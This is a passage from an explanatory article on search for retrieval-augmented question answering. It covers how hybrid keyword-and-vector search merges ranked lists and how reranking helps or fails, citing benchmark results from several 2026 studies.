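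These limits matter most for questions that combine conditions. A question about the tenth king of Nepal needs one passage, and a collection of a million passages has only a million possible one-passage results. For single-hop questions, the more common problem is that the right passage ranks somewhat too low. Leto and colleagues found in their tests that a quarter of the known answer passages for Natural Questions ranked 32nd or lower, so a system that returned ten would miss them.

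### Hybrid search and reranking

Hybrid search runs a keyword search and a vector search and merges the two lists of results. A common rule scores each passage by adding 1 ÷ (60 + its rank) from each list. A passage that ranks 3rd in the keyword search and 40th in the vector search scores 1/63 + 1/100 = 0.026. A passage that ranks first in one list and doesn't appear in the other scores 1/61 = 0.016, so passages that both searches found tend to rank higher in the merged list.

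Combining keyword and embedding search can help a lot when each misses different documents. *Cost-Pragmatic Quality Gating and Selection-Fusion Multi-Model Combiners for BioASQ* (2026) tested 3,986 biomedical questions. BM25, a keyword search, found 80.6% of the relevant documents in its top 200 results, embeddings found about 83%, and the two together found 99.3%. Roughly two-thirds of the questions depended on exact medical terms, and the rest needed a search that recognised paraphrases.

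Only 68.7% of the relevant documents were in the top ten of the merged list. A reranker, which is a model that reads the question together with each candidate passage, can move more of them into the top ten because it doesn't have to compress either text into one embedding. It's too slow to run on a whole collection, but it can sort a short list. When Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 descriptions in the small version of LIMIT, it answered all 1,000 questions correctly, while the best embedding model found fewer than 60% of the right descriptions in its top two.

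On HotpotQA with a large collection, *AB-RAG* (2026) found that reranking raised the share of answer passages in the top five from 79.8% to 86.6%. Reranking made almost no difference in an easier version with a few candidate passages per question (88.2% before, 87.5% after). In that version, embeddings alone reached 92.9%, better than hybrid search, because mixing in the weaker keyword results pushed some good passages down the ranking.

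A reranker also can't recover a passage that the search didn't return. In *From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (2026), a study of documents containing text and tables, reranking only 20 candidates put 45.8% of the relevant documents in the top five, compared with 64.4% for BM25 alone. The study attributes this to relevant documents missing from the candidates.

In the same study, hybrid search with equal weights put 72.6% of the relevant documents in the top five. GPT-4.1-mini's answer score was 0.251 with BM25, 0.282 with hybrid search and 0.350 when it received the correct documents, so hybrid search closed about a third of the gap between BM25 and the correct documents. With the same search results, the stronger GPT-5.4 scored 0.06 to 0.07 higher than GPT-4.1-mini, about twice the gain from hybrid search.
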